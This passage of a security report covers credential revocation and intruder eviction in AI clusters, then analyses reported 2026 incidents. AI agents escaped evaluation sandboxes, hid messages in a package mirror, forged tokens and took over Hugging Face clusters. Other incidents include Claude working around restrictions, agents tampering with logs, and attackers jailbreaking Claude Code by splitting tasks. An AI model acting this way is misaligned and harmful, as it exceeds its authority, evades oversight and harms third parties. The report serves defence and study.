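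Microsoft therefore turned to notices, in a system called continuous access evaluation. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) says the system builds on an open standard and has been generally available since January 2022. Microsoft's *Resilience with continuous access evaluation* lists five events that trigger a notice: an administrator disables or deletes an account, a password changes, someone turns on multifactor authentication, an administrator revokes a token, or the system detects a high risk. The service then rejects the old token and prompts the program to get a new one. Microsoft aims for this to be instant but says it can take up to 15 minutes.

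Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours because notices can end a session early, and argues that the longer lifetime makes applications more stable without weakening security. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) considers the longer lifetime reasonable only if the applications support the system properly. This caution seems justified for a cluster. If a notice never arrives, a stolen one-hour token works for at most another hour, but a 28-hour token may work until the following day. No notice is sent if the intruder steals a token without triggering any of the five events.

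For most of a cluster, hour-long tokens with a frequently updated revocation list are a good compromise. The list stays short because each entry can be removed once its token would have expired. If 100 tokens are revoked an hour, the list never has more than about 100 entries. Services also need a rule for what happens when they can't download a new list. A service that guards model weights should refuse all requests once its list is more than a few minutes old, because otherwise an intruder who can block the download could keep using a revoked token. Such a service receives few enough requests that it could also check each one with the identity provider.

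Revoking a token may not end what its holder has already started. An SSH session, file transfer or training job may check the credential only when it begins, so the operator also has to close those connections and stop those jobs.

### Evicting an intruder

If the intruder controls machines, revoking one credential achieves little, because it can read others. The order of the work then matters a great deal:

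1. **Contain.** Cut the affected machines' outgoing connections and revoke the credentials the intruder has used, all at the same moment. An intruder who notices one cut can use its remaining access to create new credentials. Leave the machines running if possible, since their memory may show what it read.
2. **Find every credential it could have touched.** List everything each affected machine could read, including keys in memory and open sessions. Then list the machines those credentials open, and repeat until the list stops growing.
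3. **Replace the signing keys.** Set up the identity provider on clean machines, create new keys there, and make every service reject the old ones.
4. **Rebuild the machines and issue new credentials.** Reinstall each machine from software that predates the break-in, including its firmware, and only then give it new passwords, keys and certificates.
5. **Confirm.** Try the old credentials to make sure they fail, and set an alarm on any further attempt to use them.

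An operator evicting an intruder has to replace stolen signing keys before replacing the credentials signed with them. If the operator gives 20,000 programs new tokens while services still accept the stolen key, the intruder can forge an administrator's token and carry on. The operator will also have to issue all 20,000 tokens again after replacing the key. The operator needs to rebuild the identity provider before replacing the key, or the intruder could misuse the new key as well. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo, who co-wrote NIST's draft guidance on tokens, says that operators should fully invalidate and destroy old signing keys.

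Missing a single credential can undo all of this. If the intruder has touched 200 credentials and the response team has a 99% chance of finding each one, the team has only a 13% chance of finding them all. One forgotten SSH key on a storage server lets the intruder back in, where it can read the new passwords as they arrive. Replacing every credential of a given kind is therefore safer than replacing only those that look suspicious.

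The hardest to find are those the intruder created. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In 2025 Mandiant saw ransomware groups exploit badly configured certificate services to make administrator accounts that survive a password reset. Spies installed a back door called BRICKSTORM on network devices, where it often survived reboots and standard clean-up. Some of these intrusions lasted nearly 400 days, but many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so they couldn't tell how the intruder had got in or what it had touched. Keeping the token log described earlier for 400 days would take less than 200 gigabytes, which a cluster operator can easily afford.

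If the response team revokes every token and replaces every signing key, its own administrators may also be unable to log in and finish the eviction. A laboratory should therefore have at least two emergency accounts that don't depend on the identity provider, with hardware keys in separate safes. Automatic lock-outs must not apply to these accounts. Because they would be valuable to an intruder, each should work only from a console on site and set off an alarm whenever anyone uses it. The team should practise with them a few times a year, so that it discovers any key that has stopped working before an emergency.

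### How fast intruders move and how long they stay

Investigators traditionally watched an intruder for days before evicting it, to learn everything it had touched. This is becoming hard to justify as intruders get faster. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to a second, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the intruder began taking data within four minutes. SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* (2026) reports that the fastest quarter of intrusions in another company's data reached the theft stage within 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier. Some gangs break in and then hand over access to another gang. Kutscher says the median time to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first gang now installs the second one's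 tools in advance.

Intruders also go unnoticed for a long time. Mandiant's median time to discovery was 14 days in 2025, up from 11. The median was 122 days for espionage, and the same for North Koreans who had got jobs under false identities. Longform, summarising the same data, gives a median of nine days when the victim found the intruder itself and 25 when an outsider reported it. Victims found the intruder themselves in 52% of cases. These figures leave out intruders whom nobody has found yet, so the true times are probably longer.

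These companies sell protection and mostly see corporate networks. Their figures also describe attacks that people directed with some help from AI. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused the breaches. An AI agent that needs no time to read, type or sleep could be faster at every step, so operators should plan for less than 29 minutes.

Human teams have long aimed to detect an intrusion within one minute, investigate it within ten and fix it within 60. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) calls this target obsolete. Even a team that met it would finish about half an hour after the average criminal had reached a second machine, and few teams meet it overnight. But faster response can't make up for slow detection. If the team notices an intruder after 14 days, cutting the response from an hour to a second barely changes how long the intruder had access.

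### When a machine should pull the plug

If an alarm goes off early, software can respond within seconds by revoking a token, pausing a job or cutting a connection. The main difficulty is false alarms. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), its hunting team's systems produce more than 14 million leads a day, from which it sends customers about 36,000 alerts a year, or one alert for every 142,000 leads. This isn't quite a false-alarm rate, because some leads concern the same incident, but a cluster that shut something down at every lead would be unusable. AI agents now trigger leads at 2.5 times the rate people do, which makes the problem worse on clusters where thousands of legitimate agents run commands all day.

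Whether to act automatically depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C the cost of a mistaken shut-off, and L the loss that a correct one prevents. Acting is worthwhile on average if pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently if

p > C / (C + L)

In a hypothetical cluster with 20,000 sessions a day and one real intrusion a year, a detector that catches 99% of intrusions and flags only 0.1% of innocent sessions would still raise 7,300 false alarms a year. About one alarm in 7,400 would be real. Pausing a 64-GPU job for an hour costs $128 at $2 per GPU-hour. If a correct pause prevents a loss of $1 million, pausing is worth the cost when at least one alarm in 7,800 is real, a threshold this detector barely meets. Stopping 10,000 GPUs for three hours costs $60,000, so at least one alarm in 18 would have to be real to justify it.

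The operator should automate measures that are reversible and disrupt little, and leave the more disruptive ones to a person. Blocking large outgoing transfers disrupts almost nothing if the cluster rarely makes them, and it protects the weights while someone investigates. Replacing one program's token takes a few milliseconds. Software should also cap how much a valid credential can do. CrowdStrike describes attackers who stole access to a company's language models and sent nearly 200,000 requests in the first two minutes. A simple limit on requests would have stopped most of these before anybody had opened the alert.

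An intruder can also trigger shut-offs deliberately. It might send suspicious requests in an administrator's name so that the system freezes the administrator's account, or set off so many false alarms that tired staff turn the system off. Automatic shut-offs should therefore apply only to the credential that made the request, after the service has verified it, and never to an unverified name. The operator can also cap automatic shut-offs at, say, 20 an hour. An intruder could try to reach that cap and then act freely, so when the system reaches it, it should block all outgoing transfers and call someone. Training can continue without those transfers for the hour or two it takes a person to look.

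## How the controls fared in real intrusions by AI systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandboxes and into production clusters at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. This is the best-documented intrusion by AI agents, because both companies published detailed accounts and outside researchers read the agents' written reasoning.

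The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a program through a given flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure its models' full hacking ability. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups, and about one in 20 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

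Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI for METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives the company's own timeline. According to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds over four and a half days.

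Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, whereas Hugging Face thought they wanted to steal the test's solutions. The agents had already found a way to generate the secret strings, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. They attacked another company to get around this check, which OpenAI did not run.

### One credential for many sandboxes

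The sandboxes had no direct internet access. They fetched software from an internal package mirror that ran JFrog's Artifactory, and many research workloads logged in to it with the same credential.

That credential let agents write files as well as fetch packages. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the mirror asking other agents to upload it. The next day agents in other sandboxes found such notes and began leaving their own. OpenAI had given the agents the credential and its permissions, so they hadn't exploited any flaw. A separate credential for each sandbox, limited to reading approved packages, would have prevented this and shown which sandbox made each request.

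OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but within days the agents had another message board. Installing a package through the mirror could create a folder in the mirror's cache, so agents with only the permissions needed to install packages could write messages in folder names. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way by 13 July. The main consequence for defenders was that hundreds of agents could soon use a password or technique that one agent had found.

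### A refresh service that accepted a forgery

On 26 June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run used the shared credential to get a genuine refresh token. They sent it to the mirror's token-refresh service together with a forged access token listing administrator rights. The service should have rejected the forgery because its signature was invalid, but it issued a new token with administrator rights and a valid signature.

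Every later check of that signature succeeded, because the mirror really had signed the token. The flaw was a zero-day, so OpenAI couldn't have patched it in advance. But the agents could exploit it only because they could reach the refresh service, which they didn't need for installing packages.

The agents created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes of getting the administrator token, so revoking the token alone would not have locked them out. They later installed plugins that let them run commands on the mirror itself.

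### Alerts that did not end the evaluations

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble well before the agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff or monitoring noticed | Response | What the agents did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Message-board activity and forbidden internet access | None that OpenAI describes | Kept using the mirror to reach outside hosts |
| 27 June | A scan of the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and decided not to stop the run | Ran their own code on the mirror |
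| 5 July | An outage, then unauthorised accounts and plugins on the mirror | Staff took the mirror offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it | Reached the internet again on 8 July, after evaluations had resumed |
| 19 July | Unusual requests linked to the mirror's identities | Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later | Read 956 secrets and became cluster administrators in the meantime |

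The 27 June alert came two weeks before the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face. Staff had worked out that agents were using the mirror to leave each other messages and to reach other machines, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. The activity probably seemed harmless because staff had traced it to an authorised hacking test, but they should have asked why the test had gone beyond its targets.

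After the 5 July alert, OpenAI treated the mirror as compromised but did not treat the agents as intruders. It evicted them from one service and two days later started more agents in the same environment. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

OpenAI has since expanded a system that monitors models' written reasoning. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but staff had received an earlier and fairly clear warning. Laboratories that run hacking tests need a rule, agreed in advance, that any activity outside the test's targets stops the test.

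### Direct connections refused, indirect ones allowed

On 9 July two agents separately gained root access on the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. One tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. Root access inside the virtual machine gave the agent no power over those controls.

The agent then used the package mirror as a confused deputy, getting it to make the connection through a different unknown flaw from the one used in June. The day before, agents had already reached a public bug tracker through the rebuilt mirror. OpenAI had enforced its rule against direct connections but left the agents a service that could connect on their behalf. Splitting the mirror into a downloader and a server with no internet connection, as described earlier, would have closed this route.

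The agents next gained a more convenient base by exploiting a web application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud company, without requiring a login. The exploit let them run commands as root. Modal says its own isolation held, and the agents stayed within that customer's container. They didn't need to leave it, because it had ordinary internet access. They also stored files in an account at another company, using a publicly leaked password.

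### User tokens that anyone could find

Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server, and OpenAI has found no sign that any agent created an account. The agents got around this by using other people's tokens. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens, all with write permission, in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site and posted them on the message board.

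Hugging Face hosted the dataset, so it could have searched the dataset for tokens in its own format and revoked them. The tokens gave the agents only the rights of ordinary users, but those rights included publishing a dataset, which Hugging Face's servers would open and process automatically.

Early on 11 July, a malicious dataset made one of these servers return its configuration, including production credentials. By 16:07 UTC another agent could run commands on a server, and the agents eventually ran code on 41 of them. The leaked tokens gave the agents access, but the more serious failure was that Hugging Face let files from any user reach a program that held production secrets, without enough isolation between them.

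Wijk and colleagues observed that once an agent had shown that the dataset method worked, hundreds of others quickly dropped their other projects to join in. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part.

### From one worker to several clusters

Shortly before midnight on 11 July, less than eight hours after the first command, an agent used a worker's service account to read a secret. The secret contained the credential for a connector, a program Hugging Face used to manage access to its Kubernetes clusters. The agent used the credential to list about 54 destinations and gained administrator-level access to a cluster.

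trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) describes the connector's credential as shared across clusters and bound to system:masters, the Kubernetes group that bypasses every role check. A worker that processes strangers' datasets could thus read a secret that opened several clusters completely. Each permission may have had a sensible purpose, as in the chain of five harmless grants, but a search of the permission graph would have found the route. Giving the connector a separate, limited credential in each cluster would have confined the damage even if the worker could still read one of them.

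The agents moved from one worker to administrative access in several clusters in under 13 hours. trackr.live quotes Hugging Face as saying that the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second. OpenAI's account is slightly narrower, describing administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a highly privileged pod in another.

Delinea's *Every credential was a read* breaks the escalation into 12 steps. In ten of them the agents read something, and in the other two they created tokens from what they had read. One secret object contained 136 keys. Delinea sells identity-security products, which may explain its emphasis, but OpenAI's account supports the basic point that the agents made most of their progress with valid credentials after running their first command.

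Those credentials included a signing key, which an agent used to forge a token for Hugging Face's storage service and download a private 731-megabyte file of test material. Like the intruders who read US government email in 2023, the agents had a forged token that the service could not distinguish from a genuine one.

The agents also took a key for Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which treats enrolled machines as internal. On 12 July they used it to enrol the sandbox on Modal. Hugging Face restricted network access to its source code, but the sandbox now counted as internal, even though it ran in another company's data centre. The agents downloaded four private repositories.

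Tailscale, which makes the VPN, says workload identity federation, network traffic logs and safer defaults could have reduced the risk. With federation, Hugging Face wouldn't have needed to store a long-lived enrolment key. An intruder who controlled the program that enrols machines could still have obtained a short-lived identity, so the VPN should also have limited which machines could join and what they could reach.

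### The refusals that held

Several controls worked as intended, although the agents got around most of them.

| Control | What it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's block on direct outbound connections | An agent with root on its virtual machine | The agent went through the package mirror |
| Fixes to the rebuilt mirror | Attempts to become administrator on 9 July | Agents used another flaw on 13 July |
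| Permissions of one Hugging Face worker machine | Wider Kubernetes listings and access to secrets | Other agents used a service account with more rights |
| Modal's isolation of its customers | Any access beyond one customer's container | The agents used that container as their base |
| Hugging Face's merge process | A draft code change entering its products | An automatic test had already run the agents' code |
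| Revocation of credentials on 13 July | Continued access to Hugging Face | Agents reported that their tokens no longer worked |

Least privilege succeeded most clearly against a GPT-5.6 Sol agent that took over a worker and obtained the machine's own temporary credentials. The agent could read details of that machine and its pod, but Kubernetes denied its requests to list the rest of the cluster or read secrets. The service account that led to the connector was on the same kind of worker. The agents found both identities, so the limits on the machine's credentials protected the cluster only until the agents used the service account.

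The rebuilt mirror kept the agents from becoming administrators for just over seven days. OpenAI had blocked the faulty token routes, which stopped the earlier attack from working. The agents tried and failed to gain administrator rights on 9 July, though the mirror issued them ordinary tokens that lasted a year. On 13 July they used a new flaw to run code on the mirror. Its signing key was still stored where software could read it, so they read the key and forged an administrator token.

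An agent used a stolen key to open a draft code change in one of Hugging Face's private repositories, with a description that Wijk and colleagues call inaccurate and innocuous. The change never entered the main code, but OpenAI doesn't say who closed the draft, so it may not have been a reviewer who stopped it. Opening the draft had also triggered an automatic test, which ran the agent's code and made a connection to the outside. A build system that runs proposed changes before anyone has approved them should run them in a sandbox with no credentials and no internet connection.

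### How Hugging Face locked the agents out

The agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters on a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says a language model that sorts security alerts helped detect the compromise by connecting separate signals. According to techtrenches.dev's *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the system then failed to alert the on-call team. Hugging Face says it has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

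The last agent action that Hugging Face recovered was on Monday 13 July, about 46 hours after the agents first ran a command on its servers. Deleting the agents' pods would not have been enough, because 11 machines had programs on them that could restart themselves, according to trackr.live. Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also asked Modal to remove the agents from the sandbox they had been using as a base.

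The revocations worked. One agent found that its token had become invalid and told the others on the board that they could no longer attack this way. Another received errors, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

The attack had already weakened by the time Hugging Face locked the agents out. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents had stopped at once, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The researchers think some outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. Nobody knows how much further the attack would have gone in the day and a half before Hugging Face acted if those agents had kept running.

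When Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attackers' commands with commercial AI models, safety filters blocked their requests because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. It advises other operators to have such a model ready before an incident. Running the model locally also keeps the stolen credentials in the logs on the operator's own machines.

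The two companies took a week to connect their investigations. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), they found out on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

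### The signing key left behind

On 19 July agents from a different model, in a separate test, broke into OpenAI's mirror again. The agents that stole its signing key on 13 July had left the key, the means to decrypt it and a program for forging tokens in a part of the mirror that anyone on the network could read. The second group found these files and signed a new administrator token. The mirror accepted it because OpenAI hadn't discovered the theft and so hadn't replaced the key.

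Deleting the original agents' accounts would not have helped against this. Neither would shutting down the model that stole the key, because the second model only had to find the files. OpenAI points out that the agents didn't need to keep a program running on the mirror because they could create new administrator credentials at any time.

The agents then used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and gain root on the host machine. From there they gained administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster. They read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets store, including credentials for its security monitoring, and created public entry points that may have exposed part of its internal network to the internet.

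Monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, three minutes after an agent had captured the secret string by the method the test intended. Software that paused the credential behind the first suspicious requests might have prevented much of the damage, because the agents read the 956 secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert.

The next day, OpenAI staff deleted six pods and 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and could have used to get back in. They also disabled 311 package repositories that the agents had used for messages, wiped the compromised machines, and began rebuilding the cluster and its storage. OpenAI also required a microVM for every research sandbox, initially blocked all outgoing traffic from the sandboxes, and eventually removed the mirror from the environment. On 25 July it stopped all use and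 training of the model that had led the attack.

### Incidents at the AI Security Institute and Anthropic

AISI also had an incident during cyber testing from 25 to 28 July, when an agent acted outside its authorisation and submitted code that a human reviewer refused. This is better evidence for human review than Hugging Face's draft change, because a person's decision stopped the code. The reviewer was also outside the systems the agent could tamper with. But as the arithmetic on two-person approval suggested, we can't infer from one refusal what a reviewer would do with the fiftieth submission of the week.

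In July and October 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents involving its own models. In October it said Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most of these cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

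In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, and the police later criticised Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report it. The agent needed no stolen token or software flaw, because the tip line accepts messages from anyone. Access controls on the site can't prevent such messages without defeating its purpose. Only Anthropic could have stopped this one, by restricting where the agent could send data.

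### Intrusions that people directed

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, including searching for flaws, collecting passwords and testing where they worked.

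The attackers got past Claude's training by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and posing as a security company that was testing its clients' defences. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, which slowed the attackers down because people had to check its results. Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts as it found them, over about ten days.

A ban of this kind is a lock-out by the model's supplier, and it can end an attack on 30 organisations at once. But the supplier has to notice the attack first, and a ban doesn't work against an attacker who runs an open model on their own machines. The victims' controls received familiar requests for access with real passwords. Anthropic didn't name the victims, so outsiders can't compare the organisations that kept the group out with those that didn't.

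Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack in early July 2026. Sysdig later found a version that targeted trained AI models on corporate networks. These models are expensive to replace and may have no backup. Cluster operators therefore need to protect the permission to overwrite or delete checkpoints as carefully as the permission to copy them. A training program can save new checkpoints without permission to delete old ones.

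### Old weaknesses, a new attacker, or a limit to controls

Many security engineers think the Hugging Face intrusion involved ordinary weaknesses that agents found faster. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends the usual remedies of isolation, least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of programs' accounts. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames a classic isolation failure, since every agent could reach one shared component with network access. Hugging Face thinks a capable human could have found the same flaws in its systems. Willison (2026) quotes its view that machine-speed attacks make such weaknesses "more expensive for defenders".

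This explains the second half of the intrusion better than the first. An ordinary audit could have found Hugging Face's exposed tokens, its worker with too many permissions and its shared administrator credential. But the agents left OpenAI's network through previously unknown flaws in a widely used commercial product. Willison notes that JFrog's next release listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI's staff. A security team that did everything on SANS ISC's list would still have been exposed to those flaws.

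OpenAI sees a new kind of attacker in the incident, which it calls the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The main evidence is how the agents cooperated. They assigned tasks, reserved shared equipment and told one another to stop when their experiments conflicted. Some deliberately ruined their own chances on the test to gather information for the others. A human gang can also divide up work, but it would struggle to switch hundreds of skilled members to a new target within hours.

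That cooperation affects the calculation of repeated attempts. If 700 agents worked separately, each would have to find every step of the route for itself. With a message board, only one agent needs to succeed at each step, and when one is locked out, the rest learn what to avoid. The defender should therefore assume that every agent in the group knows a stolen credential, and revoke it everywhere at once.

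Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that other researchers think better controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI likewise concluded that the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security. By a failure of alignment, it meant that the models pursued their goal in ways it didn't want.

OpenAI's measurements after the incident support this. It tested how often a model attacked infrastructure outside the test, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software used in the customer version. In the earlier example of three independent layers, a hundredfold reduction, from 1,000 attempts to ten, would lower the intruder's chance of getting through from 63% to 1% without any change to the network.

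Broken tasks also increased the number of attempts. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. A laboratory can remove broken tasks, or let agents report that a task is impossible and reward them when they are right.

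Measures like these help a laboratory with its own models. They don't help Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI trained or tested its agents, or anyone facing attackers who want their model to break in. Cluster operators therefore have to defend against AI intruders with the existing controls, applied more strictly than was necessary against people. A laboratory that runs agents inside its cluster should also work on their behaviour, because an agent that attacks from there already has the laboratory's computers and software and an internal network address.

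### The attempts that nobody counted

These interpretations all rest on incidents that someone noticed and chose to publish. If a control stops 999 of 1,000 attempts, the one that succeeds may be published while the rest are recorded only in a log that nobody reads. Someone who sees only the published incident will conclude that the control failed, and even the operator may never learn how often it worked.

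Even the Hugging Face case has this problem. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym that week. Wijk and colleagues received transcripts that OpenAI had selected mainly by searching for the message board, so agents that tested their sandbox alone and gave up are largely missing. The sandbox was a fairly strong barrier with one disastrous gap if it stopped 10,000 such agents, but its strength is unknown if hardly any tried to get out.

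The count of 17,600 actions at Hugging Face doesn't show how often its controls worked either. An action can fail because a control blocked it, because the agent made a typing error or because the thing it was looking for didn't exist. Only the blocked actions are evidence about the controls. Hugging Face also recovered much of its record from logs that the agents had left on the Modal sandbox, so the count would have been smaller if the agents had deleted them.

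The records are not fully reliable either. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered command outputs in about 7% of the transcripts they received. These were all small, obvious tests, but successful tampering would be harder to spot. The researchers had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. They warn that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view.

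The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, so the problem isn't confined to one company. The count can't be converted into a rate because no one knows how many agents had the opportunity, how many tried, or how many succeeded unnoticed. An operator can fill part of this gap for its own cluster by logging every blocked request, including the identity that made it, what was requested and which control blocked it.

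## Testing the controls with an AI attacker

In a test, the operator starts every attempt and can count the ones the controls stopped as well as the ones that succeeded. Nobody can count the stopped attempts after a real intrusion. Tests usually run in a cyber range, whose machines run real software but hold invented data.

The testers give an AI agent a command line on one machine, standard hacking tools, a written goal and a limit on tokens or hours. The agent runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, with no help from a person. A long run produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the software around the model periodically condenses the earlier work. The run ends when the agent reaches the goal or the limit. The testers then restore every machine to its starting state before the next run.

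Ranges test whether a model can chain many steps together. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they must order the tasks or recover from their own mistakes. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the agent gets only one try at each. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the whole attack in 3% of runs, while one that succeeds 98% of the time completes it in 52%. Real agents can retry, which weakens the effect, but a modest gain in reliability can still take models from almost never solving a range to solving it half the time.

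### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, the 32-step, 20-hour attack described earlier. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets. The agent starts with access to the network. Its goal, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach the database, it must find machines, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and figure out how an unfamiliar program works. AISI planted the weaknesses along this route.

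No model had finished the range before April 2026. That month, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had finished it in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished it in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview had done so in six of ten.

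Ten attempts are too few to tell three successes from six with much confidence. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. But the newer version probably was better, because it also solved Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system that the earlier version had never finished, in three of ten attempts.

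The Last Ones had no active defenders and little of the security software that companies normally run. In April AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to. Models were also becoming too capable for the simpler tests. In July David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that such tests measured only "the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities" (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026).

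### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range simulates the office network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research.

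The designers began with threat modelling, listing what an attacker might want and how they might get it, then choosing defences to match. The finished network followed many standard defensive practices and ran automated security controls. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and exploit a route into a network where nobody has planted one. Any route a model found would be one the designers and reviewers had missed.

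AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that solved the range | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to solve | | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | | $429 | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months of construction. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. A comparison with human attackers on the same network would be more useful.

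Sol's failure is the most encouraging part of the result. In July, Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, yet it never solved Zero Energy. Careful design therefore probably stopped a capable model, but the protection lasted only until OpenAI's next model. AISI also notes that Sol itself might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. A clean scan for known weaknesses gives an operator little assurance against an intruder that does its own research. AISI also thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models, in particular the criterion about new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

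### What the models had in their favour

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so members of the public should expect refusals if they ask for the same help. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses less often to a limited group of approved security users, and monitors how they use it. An intruder who stole the weights would face neither the refusals nor the monitoring.

A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials but effectively started as an intruder with a foothold, so the test gives no evidence about whether they could have broken in from the internet. It is good evidence about the internal controls, because the models still reached their goal and must have obtained a credential or got around a check to do so. The next version of the range will test the two starting points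 separately.

The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The models therefore had fewer ways in, since there was nobody to deceive, but also less to search. They had no internet access, so they could not look up recent flaws or download tools. AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

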